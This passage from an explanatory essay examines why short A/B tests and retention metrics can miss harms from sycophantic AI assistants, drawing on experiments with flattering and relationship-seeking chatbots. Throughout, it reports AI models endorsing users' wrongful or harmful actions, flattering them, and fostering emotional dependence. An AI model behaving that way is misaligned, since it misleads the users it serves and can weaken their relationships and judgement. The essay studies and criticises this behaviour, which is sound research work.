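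In rare cases an effect reverses. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a Facebook experiment that sent people far fewer notifications. Usage dropped at first but slowly recovered as the company continued the experiment for a year. By the end, people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

Novelty and primacy both involve *user learning*, a change in behaviour that comes from experience with the product. To measure it, a company has to separate it from everything else that changes in the meantime, such as school holidays or other updates. One method that Sadeghi and colleagues review uses three randomly chosen groups and two periods. The first group keeps the old version throughout, the second has the new version throughout, and the third switches from old to new for the second period. During that period, the second and third groups have the same version at the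 same time, and only their past experience differs:

learned effect = average for long-time users − average for recent switchers

As an invented example, suppose one group has used a flattering assistant since the first week and another group switches to it in the second. In the second week, 76% of the first group's ratings are thumbs-up, against 81% of the second group's. The learned effect is then −5 percentage points. Comparing the flattering version's ratings in week one with its ratings in week two would be less reliable, because a fall might be due to something else, such as an exam period in the second week.

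Google uses a related method for advertisements, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). Two groups see different numbers or kinds of advertisement, typically for about three months, and then both see the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. People who had seen poor advertisements became less willing to click on any. Google therefore halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, although showing more could have looked more profitable in a short test.

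The effects of a bad experience can outlast it. Kohavi and colleagues describe another bug, after which affected Bing users had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour three months later. Withdrawing HH stopped the flattery, or at least reduced it to GG's level, but wouldn't necessarily have undone any habits people had picked up in the meantime.

Early trends can also mislead. Kohavi and colleagues found that most suspected novelty and primacy effects were statistical artefacts. In one of their experiments, both groups had the identical product, yet the graph rises steeply over four days, as if users were warming to a new feature. With few users in the first days, the estimate starts far from the true value and moves closer as more arrive. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range in which the final result should lie.

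They also found no experiment at Microsoft in which one of these effects turned a statistically significant loss into a significant gain, or the reverse. More often, a significant effect grew in the same direction. They therefore saw little value in extending a test that was clearly losing after two weeks. This is a serious objection to assuming that flattery must eventually backfire in the data. But Facebook's reversal took about a year, and few companies run tests for that long. Search results also differ from advice, because a bad link wastes a minute and users notice it immediately, whereas they may not discover for months that advice about a lease was bad.

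### Seven days or twenty-eight

An invented example shows how much the choice of window can matter when costs build up slowly. Suppose a company could measure, in points, how much better or worse off the average user is each day with a flattering assistant than with the old one. Praise is worth a steady 2 points a day. The cost starts small and grows by 0.2 points a day, as users act on poor plans and stop asking friends for a second opinion. The net effect on day *t* is then

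2 − 0.2 × *t*

In a test lasting *n* days, the average day number is (*n* + 1) / 2, so the average effect is 2 − 0.1 × (*n* + 1), or 1.9 − 0.1 × *n*.

| Last day of the test | Effect on that day | Average effect so far | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 7 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +8.4 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.9 | +9.0 |
| 14 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| 19 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −25.2 |

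The flattering assistant looks clearly better after one week but clearly worse after four. Although it does harm every day from day 11 onwards, the early gains keep its average effect positive until day 19, when the average reaches zero. A company that ended the experiment after two weeks would release an assistant that was already making people worse off.

An analyst who plotted each day separately could notice the problem sooner, because the daily effect falls from 1.8 on day 1 to 0.6 on day 7. But the fall might be noise of the kind that fooled people at Microsoft, or it might level off, as Hohnhold and colleagues found when they tracked people's willingness to click on advertisements. A curve that passes through the same two points but settles at 0.3 would average about +1.1 over seven days and +0.5 over twenty-eight, so the assistant would still be an improvement. The analyst could hardly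 tell the two curves apart from one week of data.

The example also assumes that the company can measure the harm. If it counts only thumbs ratings, and users keep enjoying the praise, the result is +2 on day 7, on day 28 and after a year. The extra weeks would make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Even a perfect measurement on day 28 might come months too early to detect the harm to the café owner.

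### Harm to a few people

A test's average can hide severe harm to a small group, like the gullible minority in the therapy-chatbot simulation, however long the test lasts. If 999 out of 1,000 users gain one point each from a new version and the other user loses 100, the average still rises by about 0.9 points.

Some of the people worst affected by ChatGPT seem to have been in such a group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. The analysis followed the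 release of GPT‑5, a less validating model, and many of these people would presumably have been unwell whatever ChatGPT told them. Mental health professionals told the reporters that the group at risk could be much larger, citing studies in which 5% to 15% of the population were prone to delusional thinking.

A small live test has little chance of detecting a change in something this rare. In a group of 10,000 users, 0.07% is seven people. If a flattering version doubled the rate, the other group would contain fourteen, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven. With a million users in each group, the numbers would be 700 and 1,400, a gap that chance could not credibly explain. Running the small test for longer would help only if new cases developed in the meantime. Extra time also adds little precision to some ordinary measures. Kohavi and colleagues found that the percentage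 margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrank over a month.

Even a very large test would have missed the problem in April 2025, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

Longer tests also introduce a bias because some people leave. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that users who are active on the most days of an experiment are likely to be the keenest. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant and 600 approve of it. If 200 of the others give up during the first week, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 75% (600 out of 800), although nobody has changed their mind. For a count such as clicks, an analyst can enter a zero for everyone who left, but there is no obvious substitute for a missing opinion, so the company would have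 to ask the people who left.

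## Why coming back is not the same as being better off

People can return regularly to an assistant, and say they are satisfied with it, while benefiting less than they would with another version or with no assistant at all. This limits the obvious ways to judge an assistant over a longer period, which are to count how many users still come back after weeks or months and to ask them how satisfied they are. Both measures do allow more time than a thumbs-up for the effects of bad advice to appear.

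### The case for counting returns

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after the GPT‑4o rollback, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning to show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

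There is a good case for using return visits as a measure of benefit, because people abandon tools that fail them. Someone whose assistant keeps inventing train times will go back to the timetable, and an evaluator can see that she has left without having to define a good answer. Opening the app again next month also takes more thought than clicking a thumb while the reply is still on the screen, and paying for a subscription takes more still. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' goals because people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul".

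People's choices also deserve respect in their own right. If a retired man likes to talk to an assistant about his garden every evening, a researcher who thinks he should be seeing friends needs a good reason to count those evenings as a failure. She probably doesn't know what he would otherwise be doing, and she may mistake her own tastes for his interests.

In a December 2026 memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly active users as the company's "north star", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions*. The term means expected future revenue, converted to its value today. A Chinese report on the same memo, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), adds that Brockman called weekly users a proxy that is still a step away from revenue, and that he wants most projects to aim at shorter periods, such as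 six months.

Expected revenue covers a longer period than a week's visits, but it measures the benefit to OpenAI. A subscription at least shows that someone thought the assistant was worth paying for, whereas advertising income can grow with every extra visit, useful or not. The memo is about running the business, not training models. OpenAI also wrote in its January 2026 advertising principles that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

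### Two selves in one user

A company can misread its users' behaviour even if it wants to help them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen and moves on to the next item if the current one appeals. The reflective self decides whether to start a session, and whether to continue one when the impulsive self has lost interest. Only the reflective self's judgement counts as the user's benefit. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but chat replies can take the place of the items.

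Suppose a reply is worth *v* on average as long as the user still has something to gain, and the time it takes would be worth *W* to her elsewhere. After each reply there is a chance *q* that she still has something to gain, so she gets 1 / (1 − *q*) useful replies on average. There is also a chance *p* that a reply draws her into another turn whether or not she has anything left to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Once she has what she came for, one unwanted reply follows with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p* / (1 − *p*) on average. Each unwanted reply costs her *W* and brings her nothing. This gives

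average length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Every unwanted reply makes the session one reply longer and leaves the user *W* worse off. With invented values of *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, she gets five useful replies per session, each worth a net 2 to her. The table shows what happens as *p* rises.

| Moreishness *p* | Average replies | Average benefit | Does she come back? |
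|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.92 | 16.5 if she visited | −1.5 if she visited | No |

A developer who sees only session length can't tell this from real improvement. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, sessions average ten replies and are worth 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *p* rises to about 0.83, sessions also average ten replies, but they are worth 5.

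In this model, visits are a better signal than minutes, because the reflective self decides whether to make them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms watch the number of users as well as the length of their sessions, since long sessions and a shrinking number of users together suggest high moreishness. That is a real point in favour of retention. But a return shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. In the table, the benefit falls from 10 to 1 and the user keeps coming back, and then a slightly more moreish version makes her quit altogether. (With many users the decline would be more gradual, because people value their time differently and some would leave sooner.)

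The model also assumes that the reflective self can predict how long a typical visit will last, and that she stays away if the visit isn't worth it. But *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports evidence from a large experiment on phone use that people pay little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their problems with self-control. A user who expects to ask one quick question will open the app even if the average visit leaves her worse off, so her return wouldn't even show that the visit was worth more than nothing.

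### More visits and less benefit, or the reverse

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average user of one version of an assistant visits four times a week and gets a benefit of 1 from each visit, while the average user of another version visits seven times a week and gets a benefit of 0.2 from each.

4 × 1 = 4

7 × 0.2 = 1.4

The second version gets 75% more visits and provides 65% less benefit. This can happen even if the user never acts on impulse, because each of the seven visits is still worth making and a perfectly reflective user would make them all. She may come back on Tuesday because Monday's answer left something out, or because the encouragement has worn off.

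People do stop using tools that fail them, but this one is failing her only by comparison with a version she never sees. The second version would score higher on a test that counted visits, much as HH did in OpenAI's tests.

A user may also stop returning because the assistant helped, as the café owner might after dropping her plan. Suppose two tenants each have a landlord who is withholding a €900 deposit. The first tenant's assistant drafts a letter that cites the right legal deadline, the landlord pays, and the tenant doesn't open the app again for two months. The second tenant's assistant offers sympathy and a vague letter, so the tenant returns on days 3, 8 and 12. Under Meta's measure of activity between days 8 and 14, only the second tenant counts as retained.

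OpenAI partly accepts this point, writing that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Fewer visits are often a sign of this too. But assistants help with many different tasks, so a tenant who got her deposit back may return in spring with a tax form. Returning after a gap with a new problem is better evidence of benefit than returning the next day with the old one. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. The broader range is the more encouraging finding, though neither shows how the tasks turned out.

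Kleinberg and colleagues propose ways for a company to find out what kind of growth it has. It can survey people after sessions and see how satisfaction changes with session length. In the example with *p* = 0.9, a session of nine replies is worth about 3.7 on average and a session of thirty is worth about −5.7, so satisfaction should rise and then fall. The company can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. Neither measure is a good target in itself, because people who never use the assistant have no time on it to regret.

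Another method is to interrupt people with a suggestion to take a break. Someone who still has something to gain will carry on, while someone who is merely hooked gets a chance to leave. OpenAI introduced such reminders in August 2025. More than a year later, the company announced that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its safeguards work. In the two-selves model, it could also mean that many of those teenagers had been chatting for longer than they wanted to. Supporting either reading would require a comparison with equally long chats that had no reminder, since many of those would have ended within five minutes too.

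### Evidence from phones and Twitter

The phone experiment measured the gap between what people do and what they would choose in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*, 2026) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and had them install an app that tracked their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and tested two interventions on randomly chosen participants over about three months.

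One group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This is evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps less for a while made it easier to keep using them less. The other intervention let people set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used them, and their use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

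Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

These people would have looked like excellent customers on any retention chart. Yet 19% of participants thought that their smartphone made their life worse.

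The participants would not necessarily have been better off without the apps. Most thought their phone improved their life, and about 42% had no wish to change how much they used it. The payments raised overall wellbeing by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, and neither intervention had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of a single platform's value range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can use something too much and still gain a great deal from it, so a defender of retention can accept all the experiment's results and still say that returning users are better off on balance.

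The 31% figure probably doesn't apply to assistants. People usually open an assistant with a task in mind, and it has no endless feed. By OpenAI's count, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, whereas social media users worldwide average more than two hours a day on those platforms. Time spent is also a poor measure of this harm, since it takes very little time to send a disastrous message that an assistant has drafted.

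The finding that a small group accounts for much of the problem seems more likely to carry over to chatbots. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies by OpenAI and MIT, which found that most people had a neutral relationship with ChatGPT, but that heavy use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the correlation doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them. A company could test this with the experiment's method, by paying randomly chosen heavy users to use its assistant less for three weeks, then checking how they felt and how many went back to their old habits.

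A study of Twitter compares behaviour with stated wishes more directly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement. The researchers collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

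Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But when participants rated how much they wanted its tweets, they scored them only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and scored the political ones 0.18 lower. The political tweets it chose were angrier and more hostile to the other side. A company that looked only at the overall rating would have concluded that engagement and stated preference agreed.

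Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. Even when people thought about what they wanted to read, they chose to hear from those who agreed with them. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

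The finding about agreement applies to assistants better than the finding about anger does. If readers' considered preferences favour agreement, then asking users what they want, rather than tracking what they do, won't remove the reward for sycophancy. An assistant can also cater to that preference more than a timeline can, because it writes something new for each user, whereas Milli and colleagues could only rearrange about twenty existing tweets per person. But the study took one snapshot of each timeline, and people judged each tweet soon after reading it, so their answers were more deliberate than clicks but covered just as short a period.

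### Satisfaction, dependence and flourishing

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Joe Edelman, who works on aligning AI with human values, objects that long-term satisfaction also tracks addiction. The objection holds even when users report their satisfaction honestly, because people judge a product against what their life would be like without it, and the product may have changed what that life would be like.

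In an invented example, a retired man starts using an assistant. At first, an evening without it is worth 5 to him, because he rings a friend, and an evening with it is worth 6. A year later, he has stopped ringing and the friend has stopped answering. An evening without the assistant is now worth 2, and an evening with it is worth 4. If a survey asks how much the assistant adds to his evenings, his correct answer has risen from 1 to 2, and he is less likely to stop using it. But his evenings have got worse, from 5 before he had the assistant to 4 now.

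In the two-selves model, this is a fall in *W*, the value of the user's time elsewhere, which makes every visit look more worthwhile. *W* could fall because a programmer has forgotten how to work without help, or because a man's friend moved away for unrelated reasons and he is lucky to have the assistant. The numbers, including the satisfaction score, would be the same in both cases.

One response is to ask users about more than satisfaction. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, amandango proposes asking how an interaction made people feel, whether it made them feel more able to make their own choices, and what they were trying to achieve and how far they achieved it. The last two kinds of question could reveal that an assistant is pleasant but useless. They would be less likely to reveal that it had misled people, since a user who has taken on a false belief may feel very capable. Data on wellbeing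 over many years would be ideal, amandango acknowledges, but is hard to get.

The usual reply is that people don't agree on what a good life is, let alone how to measure one. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, a newsletter post by humanetech, calls flourishing "deeply personal" and points out that benchmarks have to simplify to be useful. A company that decided evenings with friends are worth more than evenings with a chatbot would be imposing that view on hundreds of millions of people, some of whom have good reasons to disagree. Measuring retention at least leaves the decision to them. But choosing retention is also a value judgment, because it counts every return as a benefit, including returns by people who wish they could stop.

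The phone experiment suggests a way to avoid part of this dispute. Participants set their own limits a day ahead and the app enforced them, so Allcott and colleagues didn't have to decide how much Facebook was good for anyone. A company could ask the café owner at the start what she wants from the assistant, perhaps to find out whether her plan works, and ask her three months later whether she got it. That would respect her choice without requiring a theory of flourishing. It would still miss any harm she hadn't noticed, and if she had wanted only encouragement, she would report that the flattering assistant had done what she asked.

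## What happens to users over weeks

The café owner can't report a harm she hasn't noticed, so researchers have to look for it. Several teams have done so by randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant, in experiments lasting from one conversation to a month.

An assistant may become less enjoyable as its novelty wears off, and a company would detect this if it collected ratings for long enough. A harm can also be present right after the first conversation without the user noticing it. More ratings wouldn't reveal that harm, but a different question might, even on the first day. Other harms build up over weeks of use, and detecting them takes both time and the right question.

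### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models responded to 3,027 everyday requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

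The headline figure is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which must mean percentage points. On the everyday requests, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. If the 48 were a relative increase, the models would average only 58%, but even the lowest-scoring model was 38 points above the human rate, at 77%, according to a chart caption in The Decoder, a technology news site. In relative terms, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

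The 49 appears to be the average of that 48-point gap and the models' rates on the Reddit posts (51%) and the harmful statements (47%). The 48 is more informative. The researchers picked Reddit posts that readers had condemned, so the human rate there was necessarily zero, and the 47% is the models' own rate rather than a gap between models and humans.

The 87% also excludes answers that didn't clearly take a side, and a typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 everyday requests. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted every answer instead. By that count, two of the 11 models explicitly endorsed users less often than people did, while the other nine still did so more often.

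Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT‑4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for one group and as unjustified for the other. The table shows how much higher or lower participants who received sycophantic answers scored than those who did not, in points on seven-point scales.

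| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

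On these figures, the man who has stopped speaking to his sister would be surer that he was right and somewhat less inclined to ring her, and he would think the advice was better. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

Participants trusted the sycophantic version more and didn't seem to notice its bias. In their written impressions, 7% of the sycophantic group called the assistant objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of the other group. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed the effect on participants' judgement, although they trusted the supposed person more than the AI.

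The comparison group is the main weakness. Its members talked to an assistant instructed to find them at fault, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 with the sycophantic version and 4.2 with the critical one. If a neutral conversation would have left people at 4.7, flattery would account for only half of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

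A later experiment suggests that the criticism mattered. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, so both results can be right.

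The researchers also heard only one side of the 800 real conflicts, so they could not tell who was in the right. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical assistant may have persuaded them to apologise anyway. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because Reddit's readers had already judged the person to be at fault. If those readers were right, the people who read flattering replies moved further from the truth.

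Cheng and colleagues still provide the clearest example of an immediate harm that users don't notice. They detected it with a 20-minute session and a few questions about apologising and making amends. A month of thumbs-up ratings might well not have revealed it, because the people affected rated the assistant more highly. Similarly, the Claude users who had acted on a false belief remained pleased.

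### Three weeks of advice

When someone confides in an assistant, their friends might correct its flattery, or might start to seem less understanding by comparison. A single conversation can't show which of these happens. Ibrahim and colleagues explored this in five main studies with 3,075 people.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and said what kinds of support they would want. They wanted emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (recognition of their strengths) much more from people close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and esteem support (*d* = 0.73), the two kinds that people in the first study had preferred to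 get from those close to them, but not for information.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to with their problem. Those who had talked to a sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) than those who had talked to a neutral one. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

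The fourth study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group with no assistant, which only filled in surveys at the start and end. Everyone with an assistant had four conversations with it each week. They chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, each involving something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT‑4o and kept no memory between conversations. Because GPT‑4o tends to agree with users, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral assistant's answers.

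After each session, people who used the sycophantic assistant said they felt more understood than those who used the neutral or challenging one. They also found the conversation more helpful, felt better after it, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral assistant. There was little sign that the appeal wore off. Over the three weeks, their feeling of being understood grew faster than in the neutral group, while their other ratings stayed level or slipped slightly.

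The effects outside the conversations were smaller and less consistent:

| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Size of effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant for advice | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Feeling better understood by people than by the assistant | A gap of 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
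| Time spent with others | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 |

The researchers named four main outcomes in advance: the preference for advice, feeling understood by others, humility, and rating oneself too favourably. Only the preference for advice changed clearly. The researchers had also planned to examine social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory measure. With this many outcomes, one or two can easily differ by chance. The result held up after correction for multiple comparisons, but I would want another team to repeat it before anyone based a policy on it.

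The effect is also small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the assistant seems to have changed how people felt about their social lives more than how much they socialized.

Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap in feeling understood explains 41% of the fall in satisfaction. On this account, friends compared less well with the assistant even though they hadn't gotten worse. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the gap itself. Someone who had a bad month with friends might feel less understood by them and also less satisfied, whatever the assistant did.

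These results fit an early, lasting shift better than a growing harm. The change in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted through all three weeks. The researchers report lower satisfaction over the whole period but do not report that the difference widened. Longer use might widen the difference, or people might get used to the assistant and stop comparing it with their friends.

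In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half preferred one of the other assistants, but a company that let users pick a style would still give most of them the sycophantic one, and three weeks of session ratings would have supported that choice.

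### A pleasure that fades

People seem to tire of a warm personality sooner than they tire of agreement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a model tried to befriend its users. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own, and shows personal interest in the user. It can do all this while disagreeing with the user, so relationship-seeking is different from sycophancy, although the two often go together.

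Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it was writing:

new activity = original activity + *λ* × steering vector

The model was friendliest at *λ* = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. For four weeks, participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday about personal matters or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

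At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from that rise. The rise looks like the primacy effect that might also help a franker assistant. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any point.

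This is the clearest evidence of a pleasure that fades, and a longer test of the same ratings would help with this kind of problem. Even four weeks wouldn't have reversed the result, though. At a combined 0.36 points per session, the 11-point lead would take about 31 sessions to disappear, or more than six weeks of weekday use, and the decline might level off before then.

People remained attached to the friendly models even as they enjoyed them less. Kirk and colleagues distinguish *liking* (how pleasant an experience is) from *wanting* (the urge to continue it), which can diverge in addiction. They measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models and rose faster over the month. However, most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model,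 so some of it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than growing dependence.

Other results from the same trial are better evidence that effects accumulate. People who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The gap in their willingness to disclose personal information grew from 4 points to 9. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect a month later.

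Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because wanting rose for about 68% of all participants and liking fell for about 41%, so 28% would show both by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person fitted the profile for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For relationship-seeking models and personal conversations combined, it was one more for every 11.

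Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. People also grow attached to friends whose company no longer excites them, but friends usually do them some good. After four weeks, relationship-seeking models had produced no measurable benefit or harm in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics. The personal group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was slightly better off. So people who discussed personal matters may have missed a small benefit they could have had from talking about something else, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-conversation studies.

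People in Kirk's study felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with the friendlier versions, whereas people in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week sycophancy trial felt more understood over time. Perhaps people tire of a model that acts like a friend but not of one that agrees with them. But the two trials also used different models, topics and countries, so only an experiment that varied warmth and agreement separately could settle whether this explains the difference.

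### Acting on the advice

Most of these measurements concern feelings and intentions, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people act on an assistant's advice. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers varied the safety instructions, how actionable the advice was, and whether the model had personal information about the user, but they didn't vary sycophancy.

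Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, which suggests that "following advice" included things like trying a new recipe. But people also reported following more than 60% of the highest-stakes advice. Giving the model personal information raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Discussing a problem lowered people's wellbeing for a short time compared with chatting about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A test that ended the same day would therefore have made advice look worse than it was.

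The advice in this trial was mostly sound, and a filter blocked the few answers that looked harmful, so the results can't show what happens when people follow bad advice. But they are some evidence that the intentions Cheng and colleagues measured would turn into behaviour.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran one of the OpenAI and MIT studies that linked heavy use with loneliness. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and what they talked about. People who discussed personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

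Loneliness fell a little across the whole sample, and so did time spent with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out causes such as holidays or the season. The link with heavy use is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk each day. The results are consistent with harm that accumulates over time, but they don't establish it.

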